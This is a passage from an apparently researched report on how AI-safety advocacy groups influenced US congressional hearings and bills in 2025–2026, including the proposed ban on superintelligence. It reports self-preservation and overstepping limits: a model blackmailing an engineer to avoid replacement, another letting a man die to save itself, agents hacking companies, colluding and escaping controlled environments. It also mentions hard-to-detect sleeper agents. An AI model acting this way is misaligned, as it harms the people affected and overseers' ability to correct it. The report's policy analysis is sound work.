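Beall gave opponents of preemption only limited support. When Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked about the moratorium, Beall replied that thousands of state bills could slow American companies down. He added that polls showed public support for federal guardrails, and that ideally these would be combined with preemption. He did not say what Congress should do about the moratorium, which contained no guardrails.

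Clark, the company executive, was clearer than the advocate and made the groups' case better on the issue they cared about most that week. He told Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, that states should keep the option to act until there was a federal framework. Moulton said he hoped this would inform his colleagues' votes.

### Where members got their worries about control

Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, raised the possibility of losing control of AI before any witness spoke. He played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines. He then said that AI, whether American or Chinese, "should not be released until we know it is safe", according to the hearing transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). He was already working on a bill to that effect.

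Krishnamoorthi combined two different fears. The machines in the film have escaped everyone's control, but he also warned that China would use artificial general intelligence to watch and suppress Americans, which requires an AI that obeys Beijing. Still, his demand applied to American companies too, while most of the hearing's discussion of China suggested no limits on them.

He asked for less than ControlAI or FLI, which both wanted to stop companies from developing superintelligence. His rule would apply when a company released a system, so a developer could still build a dangerous AI and use it internally. His position was closer to CAIP's, which also focused on release.

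Fourteen members asked questions or made statements. Four of them directly raised the possibility of AI acting outside human control:

| Member | What the member raised | Source the member gave |
|---|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthi, Democrat | A rogue AI army; an experiment in which a model let a man die to save itself | *The Matrix*; Anthropic's research |
| Neal Dunn, Republican | A model that blackmailed an engineer; AI that behaves well for months and then changes | Clark's newsletter, for the blackmail |
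| Nathaniel Moran, Republican | AI that conducts its own research in ways people can't always control | None |
| Jill Tokuda, Democrat | An AI that escapes a government and becomes an independent power | Beall's testimony |

Tokuda's question is the best evidence of an advocate's influence on the hearing. She told Beall his testimony had made clear that superintelligence was among the largest "existential threats". He had used the word "existential" only in his written statement, so she or her staff had probably read it. She might have asked about the loss of control anyway, but probably not in those terms.

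Krishnamoorthi and Dunn relied on work by Anthropic. In its blackmail experiment, researchers had Anthropic's model Claude act as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that the company would soon replace Claude and that the executive in charge of this was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Clark described the experiment himself in his opening remarks and stressed that the situation was extreme and artificial.

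Anthropic evidently also had the kind of private access to lawmakers that the groups were working hard to get. Krishnamoorthi mentioned an earlier meeting at which Clark, an Anthropic executive, had told him about giving Claude his diary, and Dunn greeted Clark with "good to see you again".

It is less clear why both men mentioned bunkers. Krishnamoorthi displayed a reported remark by OpenAI's chief scientist about building a bunker before releasing artificial general intelligence, and Beall had written about AI developers buying bunkers. House witnesses generally submit written testimony in advance, so Krishnamoorthi's staff could have taken the idea from Beall. But Krishnamoorthi said the remark had been reported the month before, so both men could easily have got the idea from the news.

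Anthropic's research had helped to alarm the committee, but its witness, Jack Clark, would not endorse the kind of outside testing requirement that the advocacy group CAIP had spent two years promoting. *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025) argued that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI, but that winning would not be enough unless it also got safety right. When Dunn asked whether he should be worried about the blackmail, Clark said no, because companies researched such behaviour and published the results. Dunn then asked whether Chinese AI could act one way for six months and another way afterwards. Clark said that it was possible to build such a "sleeper agent" into an AI system, and very hard to detect one. Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better". Later Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether some high-risk AI should have to pass outside verification.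 Clark thought it was too early to decide, because nobody had yet agreed on the tests.

Members could also take superintelligence seriously and want America to build it faster. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said the first country to reach it would probably become the century's superpower, and he wanted the effort to have the urgency of the Manhattan Project. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members, then asked whether too much attention to safety would slow the country down. Mahnken said it certainly could. Clark disagreed, arguing that safer products would sell better, as cars with seat belts and airbags do.

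Tokuda ran out of time before anyone could answer her question about an independent AI, which was the most direct question about losing control. She asked for written replies, but the transcript contains none.

Observers who worried about AI were nevertheless impressed. A writer for Transformer said the members' understanding would have been "unthinkable just months ago", though he admitted that his optimism might be wishful thinking. Zvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, quoted Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, who called the hearing the most serious discussion of artificial general intelligence in Congress's history. The questions suggest that some members had learned a good deal. They are weaker evidence that the groups had taught them, because members cited Anthropic more often than they cited Beall.

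Even so, the invitation was valuable to AIPN. Sixteen members attended at least part of the hearing, almost as many as the 18 ControlAI briefed personally in about nine months.

### One advocate in five hearings

Beall was the only witness from the nine groups at five AI hearings in 2025 whose witness lists are known. Four company executives testified at one Senate hearing: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the data-centre company CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft (U.S. Senate). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, testified at another Senate hearing in September (U.S. Senate).

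The other two hearings were in the House. Yll Bajraktari, who runs the think tank behind Gallup's AI poll, was one of the Oversight Committee's witnesses on 5 June, according to the U.S. House of Representatives (2025). One of the committee's subcommittees held a hearing on the future of AI on 17 September, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Shaping Tomorrow* lists Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution as the minority's witness.

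Congress held more AI hearings in 2025 than these five, so one in five isn't the rate for the whole year. The total is uncertain and depends on whether hearings about chip exports or data centres count. Think tanks supplied witnesses to at least three others that spring. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, testified at two of them. The first, in April, was about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek (R Street Institute, *Testimony in Review*). In May, he told another House subcommittee that America's AI innovators were "getting squeezed" (Thierer 2025, *Adam Thierer Testimony*). If nobody from the groups testified at those three hearings, including them lowers the rate to one in eight.

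A single think-tank analyst thus testified at least twice as often as Beall. Neither CAIP's hundreds of meetings nor ControlAI's American briefings are known to have led to an invitation to testify. Timing was part of the reason, since CAIP closed in June, when ControlAI was only starting. Republican chairs also had little reason to invite a group that wanted to ban what the White House was promoting. Beall's talk of American dominance fit much more easily into a hearing about China.

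Members heard about superintelligence even when the groups were not present. In CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, a witness told a subcommittee interested in trade secrets that leading companies planned to continue from human-level AI to systems far smarter than people. Members can also bring advocates' material to a hearing themselves, as Sherman did with Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

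### The roundtable of April 2026

A House Oversight subcommittee invited Beall to appear before members again on 16 April 2026, at a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power", which was less formal than a hearing. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news article republished by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, reports that the discussion soon turned to whether AI could dwarf every other challenge facing the country.

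Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel thought the AI race might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, said, "I don't think it's going to kill us." But he urged the federal government to fund AI safety research seriously, because people needed to know far more about how the models worked. Beall warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress neglected national security concerns. The article doesn't record how he answered Crane.

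Other members asked about more immediate concerns, including federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, AI-generated pornography, and AI's energy use. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that Congress would put sensible safeguards in place before "the house is on fire".

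None of the eight members named in the article had attended the June hearing, so the roundtable can't show whether Tokuda or Dunn had stayed interested. It does suggest that the worry had spread to other members. Anthropic was again much of the reason, as many of those present were anxious about Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities had led the company to restrict access to it. Crane might have asked his question without any advocate's help, but it was still useful to AIPN to have Beall at the table when he did.

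### Canada's hearings

ControlAI claims much more success in Canada. Andrea Miotti writes that the group's work "led to a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence" in Parliament. He and a colleague testified, as did Malo Bourgon of MIRI, and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of FLI. At least five witnesses came from three of the nine groups, compared with one in the American sample.

The witness list is good evidence of access and can be checked against parliamentary records. The claim that ControlAI caused the hearings is harder to assess. Miotti doesn't name the committee or say who proposed the study, and legislators might have called the same witnesses after reading about superintelligence in the news. Canada also had its own reasons to be interested, since Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both built their careers there.

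ControlAI had only one employee in Canada, so if its briefings did lead to the hearings, it achieved a lot with a very small staff. The claim that they did would be much more convincing if an email showed that a committee member or clerk had asked the group to suggest witnesses. ControlAI has not claimed to have caused any hearings in Washington.

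## Bills that the groups helped to write, endorsed or asked for

The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that ControlAI drew up the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the British Parliament. The bill aims to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and beyond. Private members' bills like this very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and seldom have the government's support. None of the nine groups is known to have written a bill in Congress as openly, so anyone judging their influence there has to rely on weaker evidence.

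### Five kinds of evidence

The table starts with the strongest kind.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted text | The group changed the bill | Whether the office would have made the change anyway | CAIP's three edits, if anyone could confirm them |
| Named consultation | The office took the group's advice while drafting | Which provisions the adviser suggested | Soares and Sherman's research bill |
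| Quoted endorsement | The sponsor thought the group's support worth advertising | Whether the group had any part in the text | Three press releases that quoted CAIP |
| Similar wording | The group and the office may be connected | Who copied whom, or whether both copied somebody else | Kean's letter to AI companies |
| Timing | The group could have had an effect | Nearly everything else | Sanders's briefing and his later bill |

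This order assumes that outsiders can see the evidence, which they can't for CAIP's edits. The text an office accepts from a group can also be trivial, such as a corrected date.

Groups usually endorse a bill once its text is settled, and their endorsements may affect its chances more than its contents. Some research indicates that bills with more endorsements attract more cosponsors, and studies of state legislatures suggest that support from interest groups helps bills get out of committee. But groups also tend to endorse bills that are already doing well, which would produce the same pattern.

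Timing alone is almost worthless as evidence that a group influenced a bill, because the groups contacted so many offices. ControlAI had briefed staff in about one office in six by March 2026. Some of those offices would have sponsored AI bills anyway, especially if ControlAI first approached members already interested in AI.

### CAIP's edits and endorsements

Green-Lowe says that three offices accepted changes CAIP suggested to their draft bills. Such changes, he says, might increase a safety office's powers, keep safety officials financially independent, or give new powers to an agency that could use them effectively. He had joined CAIP as its legislative director and had already written a complete model bill, so it is believable that a busy office would find his help useful.

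None of the three bills passed. They belonged to the 118th Congress, which ended on 3 January 2025, so CAIP's strongest claim about legislation concerns work it did before 2025. Green-Lowe blames that Congress's general failure to pass anything, and it was unusually unproductive. But it did pass a defence authorisation act in each of its two years, so a measure with strong enough backing could still become law.

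Green-Lowe describes the three offices only as those of fairly senior members with significant influence over AI policy, since naming them would seriously breach Washington's norms. The norm exists because members want a bill to look like their own work, and an aide who found her correspondence in a fundraising appeal would be unlikely to share another draft. He couldn't easily quote the edits either, because the text of every introduced bill is public and a reader could quickly find the sponsor by searching for a distinctive sentence.

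An outsider therefore can't check whether the offices used CAIP's wording, whether somebody else had suggested the same changes, or how much difference the changes made. A large donor might have been able to find out by phoning the aides in confidence. CAIP's donors stopped paying for its work, but their detailed reasons are private and may have had nothing to do with the edits.

The endorsements are easier to verify. CAIP publicly supported about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsoring offices included its full statement of support in their press releases. The House Science Committee also linked to CAIP's endorsements of several bills the committee recommended.

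CAIP was the only organisation listed as an endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on developing checks on the customers of companies that sell synthetic DNA. Green-Lowe feared that a terrorist could use AI to design a dangerous protein and then order the genetic material by post. He considered the bill probably the second most important of 2024 on biological risks from AI, and was exasperated that nobody else had endorsed something so cheap and uncontroversial. He argued that when experts stay silent, Congress concludes that the risk is unimportant and uses its political capital elsewhere. CAIP's endorsement probably carried more weight than usual because it was the only one, but one small group's approval was not enough to get the bill passed.

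CAIP's work on legislation in 2025 consisted largely of fifteen proposals for the defence and spending bills for fiscal year 2026. Several offices had invited such proposals, which suggests more interest than if CAIP had sent them unasked. The number measures CAIP's effort rather than its results, however, and none of the fifteen is publicly known to have become law. In May, Green-Lowe's staff were still following up with the offices. By the end of June most of them had lost their jobs, and Congress did not finish the defence bill until December. Negotiators drop many provisions in the last weeks, and by then CAIP had no team to defend its proposals.

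### Three safety bills of 2025

Three other bills introduced that year were close to something the groups wanted. Congress's records don't list a bill's outside supporters, so finding them means searching press releases and the groups' own publications.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main provision | Related demand | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Compulsory federal testing of advanced AI | CAIP's audits | In committee |
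| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Senator Chuck Grassley (Republican); a House version from both parties | Protection for AI workers who report dangers | CAIP's 2025 action plan | Not passed |
| Chip Security Act | Senator Tom Cotton (Republican); a House version from both parties | Location checks on exported AI chips | CAIS Action Fund's location checks | Not passed |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, introduced on 29 September, dealt most directly with superintelligence. The bill tracker LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a Department of Energy programme that would measure how likely advanced systems were to cause harmful incidents. Developers would have to take part and disclose material such as their code and training data. According to another tracker, LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the programme would have to assess systems that could operate alone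 for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and perhaps modify themselves to get round human control. The department would also have to draw up a plan for future oversight, with proposals for continuous monitoring of hardware and cloud computing.

CAIP had asked for much of this. Its model bill, first published in April 2024, also combined testing with some monitoring of chips, though private auditors would have done the testing. In May 2025, four months before Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, Green-Lowe complained that the senators had published a one-page framework in September 2023 and never turned it into legislation.

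The evidence that CAIP influenced the bill, which came after the group had closed, is weak. The framework shows that both senators already wanted oversight of AI when CAIP was only three months old. They had also questioned the heads of AI companies at hearings, and by September 2025 several other organisations were asking for tests. An unusual clause that Hawley's staff had borrowed from CAIP's model bill would be better evidence, but none is publicly known.

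Green-Lowe's other example suggests that turning a framework into a bill is normal. Four senators led by Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, published a two-page framework in April 2024 and had a bill ready by December. The bill covered the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction but not the possibility of an AI system pursuing its own goals.

Grassley's whistleblower bill protected employees who reported dangers to public safety as well as breaches of the law. Covering dangers was essential because there were few federal rules on AI safety for a company to break. CAIP had drafted its own model text on whistleblower protection for its 2025 action plan. But the case for such protection had already been made in public through a dispute at OpenAI and the employees' open letter of 2024, and organisations concerned with corruption or workers' rights supported the idea for their own reasons. Ted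 Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors in the House, had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so he needed little persuading from lobbyists that AI could be dangerous.

The Chip Security Act would have required a way to check the location of restricted AI chips after export, and made sellers report chips that had been diverted. This was close to what the CAIS Action Fund wanted. The bill appealed to most members of Congress because it would stop smugglers from supplying China. Representative Bill Foster toured CAIP's demonstrations in February 2025 and helped to lead the House version in May, but that timing is weak evidence of CAIP's influence. Foster is a physicist who designed computer chips earlier in his career, and few members of Congress were more likely to think of such a bill by themselves.

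ARI's favoured chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, got further than any of the three. The Senate included it in its version of the defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final one.

### Artificial general intelligence in the defence act

Section 1535 of the final defence act deals with artificial general intelligence but puts no limits on AI companies. It requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The committee must study how such AI might arise and what America's adversaries are doing to build it, work out how the armed forces could adopt more advanced systems while keeping them under human control, and then report to Congress.

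The act doesn't record who suggested this section, and at least three of the groups could have had a part in it. AIPN lobbied for "AGI preparedness" and employed former congressional staff, and its representative, Mark Beall, had told a House committee in June that the government should prepare for superintelligence. Encode had reported working on the defence bill, and CAIP had submitted proposals. The Pentagon and the armed services committees also had many reasons to want such a study. By late 2025 members of both parties used the term, so its appearance in the act is poor evidence for any one source.

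AIPN is the most plausible of the three, because the provision closely fits its main subject. A lobbying report that named the section would show that AIPN had worked on it, but only the office that proposed the language could prove that AIPN had caused it.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The groups' influence is hardest to judge for the bill that Sanders and Casar put forward in September 2026. Of the bills in Congress, it comes closest to what ControlAI had been asking for, so if the groups' work in 2025 led to any major legislation, it is most likely this bill.

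The sponsors announced the bill on 3 September and formally introduced it on the 23rd or very soon afterwards. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) gives 3 September as the date of introduction, but that day's announcement from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Temporarily Pause*, calls it "forthcoming legislation". The sponsors' release of 23 September, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency to Ban Artificial*, says that they introduced it "today". That afternoon, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that the bill still had no number. It later became S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

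The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence and pause work on other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had made safety rules. The pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* (Landes, 2026). The sponsors could have taken this figure from the European Union, which uses it to identify models that may pose systemic risks.

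After the pause, companies would have to send the department their plans before developing an advanced system and get the department's approval before releasing one. The department could order companies to modify a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or make it unusable, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could force a company to dissolve, a punishment called the "corporate death penalty".

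Every main part of the bill resembles something that one of the groups had wanted in 2025:

| Part of the bill | Closest demand | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | ControlAI's prohibition | Applies in the United States, while ControlAI wants every country to agree |
| Pause on advanced AI until a regulator is ready | PauseAI US's pause until there is representative oversight | Would start without a treaty |
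| Federal approval before release | CAIP's audits | A cabinet department would decide, with no central role for private auditors |
| A US policy of seeking international agreements | MIRI's international halt | Other governments could refuse |

The October 2025 statement called for a prohibition that would end once scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public wanted it. But the bill from Sanders and Casar proposed a permanent ban, which only a new law could lift.

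The resemblances show that the groups' ideas had reached Congress, though by September 2026 those ideas were also in newspapers, books and open letters. The definition of superintelligence is better evidence of where the text came from, because its wording is less common. Sanders and Casar's first summary defined it with the phrase "match or exceed human cognitive performance", which closely resembles LegisLetter's paraphrase of the 2025 Hawley-Blumenthal definition. The new bill also bans systems with certain "precursor characteristics", including the ability to modify their own functions, another part of the 2025 definition. The drafters may well have started from an existing bill. If so, the question becomes who wrote Hawley's definition, which is also unknown.

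The sponsors later dropped "match" from the definition. With that word in it, the bill might have banned a product that people were already buying. On the day of the first announcement, OpenAI released its model Astra, which the company's president said might count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

Another of the precursor characteristics is the capacity to deceive humans, which researchers have observed in existing models. Even with the narrower definition, a strict regulator could use that clause against many ordinary systems, though Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs.

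### Who supported the ban

None of the nine groups appears in the sponsors' two announcements or in the Associated Press report that accompanied the bill's release. That report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department*, says several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't gamble on it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course.

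Some of the nine may have endorsed the bill elsewhere, and ControlAI in particular would have had little reason not to. But sponsors choose whom to mention, and Sanders and Casar evidently thought people who build AI would be more persuasive than campaigners against it. García Martínez had made much the same choice when she opened her briefings with Hinton's name.

The bill also had supporters outside the AI safety movement. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group better known for opposing pipelines and data centres, asks members of Congress to sponsor the bill in its petition *Congress*. The petition says that top AI scientists put the chance of AI wiping out humanity above 10 per cent, so the extinction argument had by then spread beyond the movement.

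People who feared superintelligence did not campaign together for this bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that warned about superintelligence, told Roll Call that the sponsors "deserve credit" but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Earlier that month, he had called for a verifiable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping.

Sanders's known contacts with the groups are the briefing by Yudkowsky and Soares in or before March 2026 and FLI's assembly in mid-September. The assembly came after he had announced the bill, so the briefing is more likely to have influenced it. But the bill he introduced a few days after the briefing became public did not ban superintelligence. That bill, U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), dated 25 March, would have halted construction until Congress had passed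 other laws. The briefing may have come too late to change it. Yudkowsky and Soares may also have alarmed Sanders without convincing him that a ban was necessary, or he may have thought a ban had no chance yet.

### Break-ins, broken promises and laboratory staff

Sanders and Casar mostly gave events of the previous two months as their reasons. In their first announcement, they pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had admitted their AI had hacked into other companies' systems. They quoted messages that OpenAI's agents had sent each other during the July attack, including "We should obey collective", and complained that the company had taken nearly two weeks to discover the breach. They also mentioned that scientists had used AI to create new viruses.

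The sponsors also pointed out that Meta had said it would "stop development" of a system it could not make safe enough, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar commitments. They accused all three companies of doing nothing meaningful to honour these commitments and presented the bill as a way to make them do so.

The bill's text reflects these causes. One of the department's jobs would be to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and the sponsors' examples were subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. The emphasis on unauthorised attacks fits the July break-ins very closely, although a bill written in 2025 might also have included both examples, since safety researchers had worried about them for years.

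Warnings by laboratory staff had less to do with the bill's origin. In September Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His former colleague Samuel Marks added that developers carried on because of commercial incentives and the fear that less responsible companies would get there first. Common Dreams reports that Sanders cited Coxon's statement and said, "That is why I will soon be introducing legislation to ban superintelligence." Sanders had announced the legislation about a week before, so the warning can't have given him the idea, though it may have strengthened his resolve or helped him attract supporters.

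Sanders already thought that AI might be catastrophic before the break-ins. The first finding in the March draft of his Senate data-centre bill was that experts and industry leaders had warned of "catastrophic consequences" from unchecked AI. His proposed remedy changed between March and September.

Other members reacted to the same events without proposing a ban. In September ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, citing the agents that had escaped from controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The break-ins therefore largely explain why Congress acted when it did. They don't fully explain why Sanders and Casar chose to prohibit superintelligence, since a hacking incident could as easily have led to a computer security bill.

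The groups' best claim to influence is over the proposed ban on superintelligence. They had spent more than a year telling legislators and the public that superintelligence was the real danger and that governments could ban it, and Sanders had heard the argument from two of its best-known advocates. He already knew the proposal when OpenAI's agents attacked real companies over three days in July, though those attacks may have done more for the ban than any lobbyist had. Without a document or a witness from either office, it is a reasonable guess that the idea came from the groups, but it is not confirmed.

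### After the November elections

Common Dreams reports that Sanders and Casar said the bill should be a top priority if Democrats won Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, but Landes found both versions of the bill still in committee afterward. By then, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, had also called for a pause, federal regulation and a permanent ban.

On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". He cited recent disruptions to banking, air travel and email, and warnings from researchers and company leaders. He conceded that the fears might be misplaced, but said, "I would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). The Trump administration said the disruptions were not major coordinated cyberattacks.

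The bill will die when the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it in the next one, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). Democratic committee chairs could then give it the hearing that Republicans had not. Trump could still veto it, and in September he told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so the sponsors would need many Republican votes.
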